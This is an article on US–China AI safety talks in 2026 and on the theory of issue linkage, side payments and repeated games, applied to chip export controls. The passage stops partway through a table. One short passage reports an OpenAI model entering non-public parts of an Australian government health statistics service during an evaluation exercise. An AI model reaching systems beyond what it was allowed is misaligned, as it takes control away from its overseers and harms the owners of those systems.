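# Issue linkage and securitization in US–China AI safety talks

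## US–China AI talks and the dispute over chips

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and in 2026 their governments began to negotiate over AI's dangers. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, and AI came up at each meeting. Their officials have started a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have announced no limit on what either country may build. Over the same months, the two governments continued an older dispute about chips. Washington restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing wants the restrictions loosened.

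### What the talks count as AI safety

The two governments' official announcements describe the subject of the dialogue only as the risks and benefits of AI. Remarks by officials and by scholars close to the policy debate show more clearly what each side has in mind. Many of these remarks appeared around the May summit in the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

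One worry is that non-state actors such as criminals, terrorists or hackers could use a capable model to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the talks on the American side, said in May that their purpose was to stop powerful models from spreading to such people. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also counted cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors among the most pressing risks, so the two sides have some common ground.

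Xi's statements repeatedly refer to human control, a phrase that covers two different problems. The first is that an AI system may act in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop, an unsolved engineering problem that no government can fix by decree. The second is that commanders may let an AI system make a decision that people ought to make, such as launching a weapon. An order from the top would do much to prevent this. The two countries already have an understanding on this second problem, having agreed in late 2024 on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants to turn that understanding into detailed operating rules and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established Beijing think tank, seem to have had the engineering problem in mind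 when they warned that a loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial emergencies.

Xiao warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A case from June 2026 suggests how this might happen. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the American company OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese ministry that found an American model on its servers would have much less reason to believe such an explanation.

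### Chips and export controls

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's output is good, and both training and everyday use consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of these multiplications can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor does relatively few at once, while an advanced AI chip does thousands and fetches the numbers from memory fast enough to keep up. Developers of leading models connect tens of thousands of these chips and run them for weeks or months to train a model, then need more chips to serve their customers. A developer with fewer or slower chips can still train models, but it has to make them smaller, take longer or look for more efficient methods.

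The United States has broadly restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department requires a licence to sell China chips above certain performance levels. It also restricts sales of chipmaking tools, because China could use the best tools to make the chips itself. A newer target is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in a third country instead of importing chips. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again.

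Chinese officials argue that the chip controls hold back their companies. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) set this complaint beside Trump's case for unfettered development. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that loosening the controls was one of Xi's top requests in September. China has its own leverage through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Beijing put export controls on them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 Washington was still asking for shipments to return to an acceptable level.

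### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a dialogue between the governments. The two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since they met in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

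The foreign ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent described it narrowly, as a way to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda that includes the safety of the models themselves. The American and Chinese accounts also differed on other issues. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* lists American claims of agreement on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not confirm.

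The presidents also agreed in Beijing on a Board of Trade, a standing body for bargaining over tariffs. Its remit appears to be "non-sensitive goods", which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets as excluding advanced chips, AI and export controls. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says China was still looking to prevent new export controls as well as new tariffs.

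Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In the meantime, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in June in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He held this view while in charge of talking to China about the dangers both countries share.

### Washington, September 2026

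The first exchange took place in New York during a round of trade consultations just before Xi's state visit. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue.

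On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. Xi, speaking beside him at the White House, said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry then published its account of the private talks, which *'Always under human control'* (Stan 2026) quotes at length. In the ministry's account, Xi proposes that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning. Trump may have been more forthcoming in private than in public, but the only evidence for this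 is the Chinese account.

The two governments' written statements were closer together. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the White House text next to that of China's State Council, and they match almost clause for clause. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the State Council continued to write "AI".

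Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Bessent has since said that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack, which the channel is supposed to prevent.

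A warning system is about the least that two rivals can agree on, since neither has to slow its research or let inspectors in. That same week, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, had asked the UN Security Council for much more, including a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ways for governments to verify each other's promises. The September texts contained nothing of that sort, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries and a two-month extension of the trade truce, but no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

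### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations before the third meeting. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither item.

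The presidents met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three descriptions of what they settled on AI have come out since, and they do not coincide:

- Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition". The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later Trump was describing an agreement to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).
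- Bessent told the business channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.
- The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, whose report Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, republished, has Xi calling for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump, in the same report, names super intelligence as an area for cooperation, after farm products and energy.

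Xinhua's summary mentioned neither guardrails nor a rule about military decisions. Such summaries are short and selective, so the omission is not a denial. But a commitment that only one party has described is weak, and Bessent described it inconsistently. He first spoke of "any military decisions," which would include a drone choosing a single target, and then of major military operations. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, commanders could follow it while leaving most targeting to machines.

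Trump had not softened his public position on regulation either. On the day of the meeting, he told the assembled leaders that he would not allow strong rules meant to control or suppress AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. They are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

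### One technology, two negotiations

The safety talks and the chip dispute both concern more capable AI models. Chinese companies want advanced chips to train such models, so an American official can defend export controls as a safety measure. Bessent came close to doing so after Shenzhen, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

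A government affected by such measures can see this reasoning as a pretext. In September, the representative of Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organization that China launched in July, told the Security Council that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of the American chip controls. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in May that China and the United States could share incident reports and methods for evaluating models, provided the sharing was mutual and the United States did not define the framework alone.

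It is hard to think of a substantial safety measure that would not affect the competition between the two countries. A joint cap on the size of training runs would slow both and preserve whatever lead the United States had when it took effect. Even exchanging test methods reveals something sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help an attacker contains hints about what that help would involve. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warned that distrust could hamper even that.

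In September the American side kept chips out of its safety proposal in the same week that Xi came to ask for looser chip controls. The alternative would have been issue linkage, which means negotiating two or more issues together so that the outcome on one depends on the outcome on another. Governments that cannot agree on either issue alone sometimes agree on both together, but sometimes a quarrel over one issue prevents agreement on the other. The theory of issue linkage should help to show whether the separation was wise, and when tying AI safety to chips, tariffs or other concessions would make an agreement easier to reach or block one.

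Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Scholars of securitization ask who presents the issue this way, who believes them, and what is then removed from ordinary politics and bargaining. Cai used the same term in May, when he warned against making AI security an excuse for "securitizing civilian AI", scientific exchange and open-source models. The question here is whether two governments that each treat AI as a national security issue can still cooperate on the technical work of making it safe.

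## How joining two issues can make a deal possible

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) defines issue linkage as "the simultaneous negotiation of multiple issues for joint settlement". Joint settlement means that neither part takes effect unless both do, though negotiators may discuss each issue in a different room with different experts. The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, worked this way. Members had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, so a government that wanted lower tariffs also had to accept rules on intellectual property and foreign investment (Conconi 2018, *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*).

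### What counts as linkage

A side payment is a benefit, such as cash, that one party gives another only to compensate it for accepting an agreement that would otherwise leave it worse off. Issue linkage adds a second dispute that the parties would have reason to negotiate even without the first, such as tariffs between the United States and China. Side payments and linkage can be hard to distinguish, because a tariff concession may serve the same purpose as cash. Conconi points out that governments rarely pay each other in cash, which helps to explain why they look for compensation in their other disputes.

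Two deals that leaders announce on the same day are linked only if one would have failed without the other. The September summit produced both the AI warning channel and a two-month extension of the trade truce, but the published statements on AI did not make either conditional on the other. There may have been a private understanding, but without evidence of one it is safer to assume the deals were separate.

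Disputes can also spill over, when anger about one issue damages talks on another without anyone proposing an exchange. For example, Chinese officials might skip an AI meeting because a new chip rule had annoyed Beijing. This would become linkage if they offered to come back in exchange for Washington withdrawing the rule.

Economists use "linkage" more broadly. Conconi follows a classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi, who calls joint bargaining "negotiation linkage". Maggi adds enforcement linkage, in which a government punishes a broken promise in one area with sanctions in another, and participation linkage, in which it threatens sanctions in one area to make a country join an agreement in another. Participation linkage suits problems such as climate change, where a country benefits from other countries' efforts whether or not it makes any itself. Some AI safety measures also benefit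 countries that do nothing. If China kept terrorists from using its most capable models, every country would be safer.

### Trading concessions across issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that linking issues could benefit both sides. At the time, most of the well-known proposals for linkage seemed to come from governments trying to extend their strength in one area to another. The paper drew on the economic theory of exchange, in which two people with different tastes both gain by swapping goods. Governments can swap concessions in the same way. An agreement may produce a large combined gain and still fail because nearly all of the gain goes to one side. If the governments will not settle the difference in cash, a second issue that mostly benefits the other side can take the place of payment.

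This example uses two issues, an AI safety accord and a cut in American tariffs on Chinese goods. The numbers are illustrative and show each side's gain or loss relative to its no-deal outcome, which is set at zero.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety accord | +6 | −2 |
| Tariff relief | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

China would refuse the accord without the tariff cuts because it would lose 2, and the United States would refuse to cut tariffs without the accord because it would lose 3. If neither takes effect without the other, each side has a net gain of 3, so both can sign.

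In general, each side must be better off with the whole package than with no deal. A large combined gain is not enough. If tariff relief were worth −7 to the United States and +10 to China, the package's total value would rise from 6 to 7, but the United States would lose 1 overall and refuse.

This condition holds only if the two sides value the issues differently. In the table, the accord matters twice as much to the United States as tariffs do (6 against 3), but less than half as much to China (2 against 5). If China also cared twice as much about the accord as about tariffs, losing 10 on the accord and gaining 5 on tariffs, the package would leave it 5 worse off. Whatever the numbers, if both sides care more about the accord than about tariffs, tariff relief cannot make up the loss to the side that gives way on the accord.

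Negotiators can usually vary the size of a concession. If the value each side places on tariff relief is proportional to its size, China would accept the accord for anything more than 40 per cent of the full relief. At 40 per cent, China breaks even and the United States gains 4.8, while with full relief each side gains 3. Linkage therefore makes a deal possible, but the two sides can still fail to agree on how to divide the gain.

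The order in which the two issues are settled also matters. If the United States cut its tariffs first and could not reverse the cut, China would already have its 5 and no reason to accept an accord that leaves it 2 worse off. Conconi describes a related result by the economist Brian Copeland, who compared joint talks on trade and pollution with talks that settle trade first. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding free trade deal before they negotiate on pollution. Free trade commits them to pollute more if the environmental talks fail, so their trading partners enter those talks with more to lose.

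Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a stronger party use its power for a one-sided gain. Removing an issue can have any of the same effects. For example, if China insisted on adding a demand worth +1 to itself and −4 to the United States, the package in the table would fail, and dropping the demand would rescue it. Sebenius also warned that extra issues add complexity, create unforeseen connections and require more information. Conconi sees such costs as one reason why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones, which have many more members. Talks between only the United States and China avoid the difficulty of satisfying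 many members.

### Inducement and threat

The tariff relief in the table is an example of linkage by inducement, in which a government offers a gain on one issue in return for a concession on another. In linkage by threat, it imposes or threatens a loss on one issue to obtain the concession. Suppose the United States threatens new tariffs instead of offering relief, and the tariffs would cost China 4 and the United States 1. China accepts the accord because it is worth −2 to China, while no deal is worth −4. The United States gains 6 instead of 3, and China ends up 2 worse off than before the talks.

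China's choice meets the general condition in both cases, since −2 is better than −4. But with the threat, the United States has deliberately made China's no-deal outcome worse. So a signed linked agreement does not show that both governments gained from the linkage. A government that makes a threat also loses little if the threat works and more if it fails. The United States would lose 1 by carrying this one out, and China might doubt that it would.

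In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) used games between two governments with two choices each to distinguish threat-induced linkage from mutual linkage. Mutual linkage applies when both governments, acting independently, reach an outcome that both like less than a particular alternative. Each then has a reason to make its conduct depend on the other's, and neither has to threaten anything beyond a return to acting independently.

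Some governments use both inducements and threats in the same programme. Conconi describes the conditions the European Union attaches to its reduced tariffs on imports from developing countries. The EU can withdraw the reduction from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. It gives further reductions to vulnerable countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

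Whether a proposal is an inducement or a threat depends on the starting point, which the parties may disagree about. If Beijing now offered to resume full shipments of rare earths in return for a concession on AI, its officials could call this a reward, while American officials could answer that China was only offering to stop a punishment.

### Tactical and substantive linkage

The package in the table joins two unrelated issues, since cutting a tariff does not make an AI model safer. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, would have called this tactical linkage, in which negotiators join unrelated issues to get something they could not get on one issue alone. Tactical linkage can also hold a coalition together. Haas drew on the political scientist Robert Rothstein, who thought that developing countries had bundled their proposals on commodity prices in the 1970s for this purpose.

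Linkage is substantive when negotiators come to believe that the issues are parts of one problem, so that they cannot solve one without dealing with the other. Haas was mainly interested in how they come to believe this. Governments redefine old issues and group them in new ways as they learn more about causes and as their own goals change. Haas did not expect this to happen quickly in a new field, because experts at first disagree about both the facts and the goals, and they tailor their account of the facts to the goals they favour.

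Negotiators can also package issues too early. Haas gave the example of the law of the sea negotiations, which covered matters as different as shipping and seabed mining. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, quotes and rejects his complaint that these were "a very heterogeneous group of concerns", with only their location on or under the water in common. Whoever is right, variety is an advantage in the kind of exchange Tollison and Willett described, even if no theory connects the issues, because governments that care about different things have more to swap.

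To recognize substantive linkage, Haas asked how negotiators had defined their items before a session, whether they then regrouped them under larger headings with more ambitious goals, and whether they were all coming to accept a core idea behind the regrouping. The US–China talks of 2026 show little of this. AI has its own dialogue, and the new Board of Trade apparently will not discuss AI or chips. The closest thing to a core idea is human control, and the two governments have described even that differently. Chips are much more closely tied to AI safety than tariffs are, because they affect which models a country can train, but Washington and Beijing do not agree that restricting them makes anyone safer.

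### Bargaining at home

The table treats each country as if it had a single set of values. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, dropped that assumption and described international negotiation as a game at two levels. At the international level, negotiators look for terms they can both accept. At the domestic level, each has to get those terms past the people who can block them. Putnam called this second step ratification, and he included much more in it than a vote in a legislature, since ministries, interest groups and armed forces can also block a deal. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. The idea therefore applies to China as well, although outsiders can see much less of the domestic process there.

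A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that would get enough domestic support in a yes-or-no choice. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a larger win-set also weakens a country's negotiator, because the other side can push for more. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a proposal has a good reason not to concede it. Putnam thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship could not make this excuse as credibly. By that reasoning, Trump can cite domestic opposition more convincingly than Xi. A win-set is also smaller when people expect to lose little if there is no deal, because they will turn down more proposals.

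A country may refuse a package that benefits it overall if the groups that lose from it can block it. China's gain of 5 from tariff relief might go mostly to exporters, while its loss of 2 on the accord falls on AI companies and security ministries. If the ministries could block the accord and the exporters had little influence, China would refuse a package worth +3 to the country. Putnam concluded that negotiators should value a concession by how much it raises the chance of ratification abroad. A small benefit for an undecided group can raise that chance more than a large one for a group that already supports the deal.

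Packages are also difficult to put together because the government department that cares most about an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the law of the sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining rights. If each department sets the position on its own issue, foreign governments will almost certainly reject the resulting package. Someone with authority over all the departments has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Today, the Treasury Secretary leads the AI talks and the Commerce Department licenses chip exports, so an exchange involving both would probably require the president to decide.

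Linkage can also change what is possible at home. Suppose most legislators oppose a policy, but some would accept it in return for more jobs in export industries. If those jobs depend on demand in another country, no domestic bargain can supply them, but a foreign government can by agreeing to stimulate its own economy. Putnam called this synergistic linkage. It adds an option that domestic politics could not produce, so no one has to change their mind about what they want.

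Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States committed to lifting controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of this. In each government, a minority had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been too weak to get it adopted. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant in public.

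Domestic disagreement can make a deal easier by giving the negotiator more room to bargain. Suppose that 45 per cent of the people who must ratify would accept only agreement A, another 45 per cent would accept only agreement B, and the remaining 10 per cent would accept either. If the alternative is no deal, A and B each have 55 per cent support, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other country will sign. If instead 90 per cent would accept only A and 10 per cent would accept either, B has only 10 per cent support, and the negotiator can agree only to A.

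For the US–China talks, this suggests looking for people in each capital who already want what the other side is asking for. Some Chinese scholars have warned publicly about loss of control and attacks by non-state actors, and an American request for safety measures might strengthen their position. It might also weaken it. Putnam expected foreign pressure to cause a backlash more often when people see the country applying it as an adversary.

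A deal that both countries would ratify can still fail if the negotiator does not want it. Putnam estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations. Britain and France were also willing to accept the reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson refused, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

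### A president who controls the agenda

Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, built a model around this power in which the players are a president, a legislature and a foreign government. Only the president can propose a policy, and if either of the others vetoes it, current policy continues. Each player knows what the others want.

In a simple version of the model, the possible policies on each issue lie on a line from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0, the legislature wants 1 and the president wants 0.5. On one issue, current policy is at 0.75. The president would like to lower it, but the legislature vetoes any move further from 1. On the other issue, current policy is at 0.25. The president would like to raise it, but the foreign government vetoes any move further from 0. These vetoes keep both policies where they are.

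The president then offers both changes as a package. With two issues, a policy is a point on a square, and each player prefers policies with a shorter straight-line distance to the point that player wants. Current policy is the point (0.75, 0.25), which is about 0.79 from both the legislature's preferred corner and the foreign government's. The president proposes (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 from each. Both accept, and the president gets exactly the policy the president wanted on both issues.

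Musgrave gives the two issues equal weight for every player, but an exchange can still help both sides because of how the model measures distance. A player gains more from a step on an issue where policy is far from what it wants than it loses from an equal step on an issue where policy is already close. The legislature gives up 0.25 where it was nearly satisfied and gains 0.25 where it was not, and the foreign government does the reverse. If the players added up their distances on the two issues, the package would leave both as well off as before. The model therefore still depends on the two sides valuing the concessions differently.

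The president makes the proposal, and so can choose whichever acceptable package comes closest to what the White House wants. If the legislature bargained directly with the foreign government, it could get terms it liked better. Musgrave also treats the two issues as unrelated, and criticizes Haas as well as Tollison and Willett for assuming that linked issues must be intrinsically connected. This seems unfair to Haas, whose tactical linkage needs no such connection.

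Presidents control the agenda, so a president who sees no advantage in a package can decline to propose it, even if the legislature and the foreign government would both welcome it. Congress has little chance of arranging the exchange itself, because the president can veto legislation and the Logan Act bars unauthorized Americans from negotiating with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. The White House is also far better equipped to research, negotiate and carry out an agreement than two chambers divided by party.

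President Richard Nixon used this power in 1971. Nixon had tied Japan's textile exports to the return of Okinawa, and the American textile industry wanted limits on imports from Taiwan as well. Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening Taiwan and other exporters with American troop cuts. Nixon and the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected the idea at once. Connally did not know that they were secretly preparing an opening to Beijing, which a quarrel over Taiwan's security could have upset. Musgrave concluded that a president's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it.

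The model fits relations between Washington and Beijing less well than relations between allies. It assumes that everyone knows what the others want, which Musgrave defended partly by arguing that a government can make good guesses about its allies, but rivals have more to hide. The model also leaves out threats to make matters worse than they are now, because the worst result of a veto in the model is that current policy continues.

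It may explain why the United States kept chips out of the September proposal. If a safety accord were worth only 2 to the president, instead of the 6 in the table, he would not propose giving up something worth 3 to get it, however much China wanted the exchange. Trump's remark that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" would fit a low value. But negotiators have an incentive to understate what they would accept, and a president who badly wanted an accord might have said the same thing.

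## How joining issues can block or break a deal

A deal that links AI safety to tariff relief can fail even if its terms would benefit both governments. The side that proposes it may look desperate, and accepting it may leave a country dependent on its rival. Each added issue also gives someone at home a reason to object. No court can enforce the deal, so it lasts only if both governments continue to find it worth keeping after they sign.

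### What an offer gives away

An offer to link issues shows that a state is willing to compromise, but it may also suggest that the state is weak. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that this often gets in the way of linkage in a crisis, because states hold back offers that could have settled the dispute. For example, if Beijing offered to let outsiders test its most capable models in return for looser US chip controls, American officials might consider the exchange fair. They might also conclude that the chip shortage was hurting China more than they had thought, and hold out for more concessions.

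*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) describes a model by Morrow in which the state that offers to link issues keeps secret how it values war. The state that receives the offer can attack, and striking first brings an advantage, so looking weak can invite an attack as well as a worse bargain. In AI talks the likely penalty is only a worse bargain, so Morrow's argument applies with less force, though that penalty is still reason enough not to offer a link.

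Trager thinks discussing several issues can also make rivals more believable. If only one issue divides them, a government will claim to be firm whether or not it is, so the other side learns nothing from the claim. With two issues, a government can give up one demand to make the other more convincing. In Trager's model, one government makes demands, its rival decides what to concede, and the first government then accepts the result or goes to war. The last step could equally be signing or refusing an agreement.

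In Trager's numerical example, the demanding government values getting its way on both issues at 50 and war at 20. Losing an issue lowers its payoff by 35 if the issue is important to it and by 5 if not. Suppose chips are important to it and tariffs are not. If it admits this, the rival concedes on chips and keeps its tariffs, which leaves the demanding government with 45. If it claims that both are important, the rival concedes both 64 per cent of the time and neither the rest of the time, which leads to war. The bluff is then worth 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2, less than the 45 the government gets by being honest.

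Some bluffing remains, because governments that care about neither issue still claim to care about both. Even so, after hearing this claim, the rival thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that the other government would fight unless it won on both issues, up from 36 per cent.

Trager assumes that how much a government cares about one issue is unrelated to how much it cares about the other. But Trager concedes that when two issues are very similar, giving way on one may signal a willingness to give way on the other. This is a problem for the proposed "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would loosen export controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. Both the controls and the commitments affect how capable Chinese models can become, so an American concession on chips might lead Beijing to expect concessions on safety too. A concession on farm tariffs would reveal much less about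 American willingness to compromise on safety.

Morrow's pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials take every offer of compromise as weakness, and Chinese officials know this, China will make no such offers. The Americans will then never see an offer made from strength, so they will have no reason to change their minds. Governments can partly avoid this by letting scholars or a third country suggest the exchange, so that neither side has to propose it.

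### The fear of hold-up

In *States Held Hostage*, Carnegie (2014) argued that states pass up beneficial cooperation because they expect the other side to use their dependence later to extract political concessions. This hold-up problem can block a deal even when both sides would have fully complied with its terms.

For example, suppose Chinese companies could spend 10 on data centres designed around American chips. As long as replacement chips and software kept coming, the centres would bring in 15, for a profit of 5. But once the companies had spent the 10, losing the supply would cost them the full 15. Washington could then ask Beijing for a concession on another issue, worth up to 15, in return for continuing the supply. A concession worth more than 5 would leave China worse off than if it had never built the centres. A government that foresees this may prefer slower domestic chips.

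American officials have the same worry about rare earths, and an AI agreement could create a new dependence. If American agencies came to rely on Chinese warnings about AI incidents, Beijing could threaten to stop sending them during a dispute over Taiwan. The channel agreed in September is probably too limited for this to matter much. A shared system for monitoring data centres would pose a greater risk, since each country might stop developing its own means of monitoring the other.

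Carnegie's solution is international institutions, which she found most benefit the pairs of states that have the most trouble cooperating. Allies usually have other reasons not to exploit each other. The United States and China have few such reasons, and their AI dialogue has no arbiter that either could turn to if the other made a new demand.

### More people who can say no

The warning channel needed the consent of relatively few officials. Adding chips would bring in the Commerce Department, members of Congress who want strict controls and, on the Chinese side, chipmakers who might lose customers to Nvidia. Suppose each issue has one group that can block the whole package, and each group independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. A package of two issues then has a 64 per cent chance of passing, and a package of three has a 51 per cent chance.

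This calculation understates the chance of a deal if a new issue also attracts supporters. Conconi describes research which found that American companies lobbying on free trade agreements supported them in 99.25 per cent of cases, and spent more when legislators seemed less likely to ratify them. Nvidia would gain from looser chip controls, so an exchange that included them could give a safety accord a wealthy supporter in Washington. But everyone who opposes selling the chips would then have a reason to oppose the accord.

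Domestic promises can also make a package more fragile after it is signed. *Linkage Politics* (1997) models governments that tie cooperation at home to cooperation abroad, so a broken promise in one can end cooperation in the other. Suppose the White House won over farm-state senators by adding Chinese soybean purchases to a safety accord. If Beijing missed a purchase target, the senators might turn against the accord even though neither side had broken its safety terms.

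Governments sometimes link issues for a domestic audience. Skinner (1994), in *Executive and Congressional Use of Security Linkage During the Late 1970s*, found that American linkage towards the Soviet Union was as much about the domestic politics of defence as about Soviet conduct. A foreign government has trouble satisfying demands made for domestic reasons, because its concessions do not remove those reasons.

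Each side gained only 3 from the earlier package of a safety accord and tariff relief, so the added complexity that Sebenius warned of could outweigh that gain. Longer talks are a particular problem in AI because test methods that officials agree on for this year's models may be of little use by the time trade negotiators have settled next year's tariffs.

### Paying for a promise

A side payment avoids some of this trouble because it adds no second dispute, but the promise to pay has to be credible. States have no reliable way to bind each other, and Ethan Kapstein concluded in *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025) that governments are more likely to stick to a side payment if its political or economic burden on them is small. Climate finance is a discouraging case, since rich countries have paid developing countries billions less than they committed, according to Princeton's School of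 Public and International Affairs.

The recipient of a side payment can also default. Suppose a safety accord costs China 2 a year for five years, and Washington pays 12 in advance. The payment covers the total cost of 10, but China could stop complying after a year, having spent 2 and received 12. If Washington instead paid 2.5 a year for as long as China complied, stopping would save China 2 a year but forfeit 2.5 in payments. Kapstein therefore recommends thinking of side payments as a flow, and expects them to be small.

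The same reasoning applies to chips. Washington could not repossess a large shipment already running in Chinese data centres, but it could withhold next quarter's export licences. A steady supply would give China a continuing reason to comply, but it would also make China dependent on US licences and so vulnerable to hold-up, in which Washington threatens to withhold them unless China makes new concessions.

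### When one agreement can enforce another

Economists and political scientists study how promises last with a repeated game, in which two governments meet again and again and decide each time whether to cooperate. Let g be what a government gains once by cheating, and c what it then loses in every later period because cooperation has broken down. The government gives a loss one period ahead a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, a loss two periods ahead a weight of δ², and so on. Its future losses add up to

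δc + δ²c + δ³c + … = δ/(1−δ) × c.

Cooperation lasts if g is no larger than this sum. A government has a high δ if it is patient or expects the relationship to continue. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) accounts for the second case by including the chance of another round in δ. A president who thinks a successor will scrap the talks therefore has a low δ.

With δ = 0.5, δ/(1−δ) equals 1, so the test is whether g is at most c. The following numbers are illustrative and are the same for both countries.

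| Agreement | Gain from cheating (g) | Loss per period (c) | Result at δ = 0.5 |
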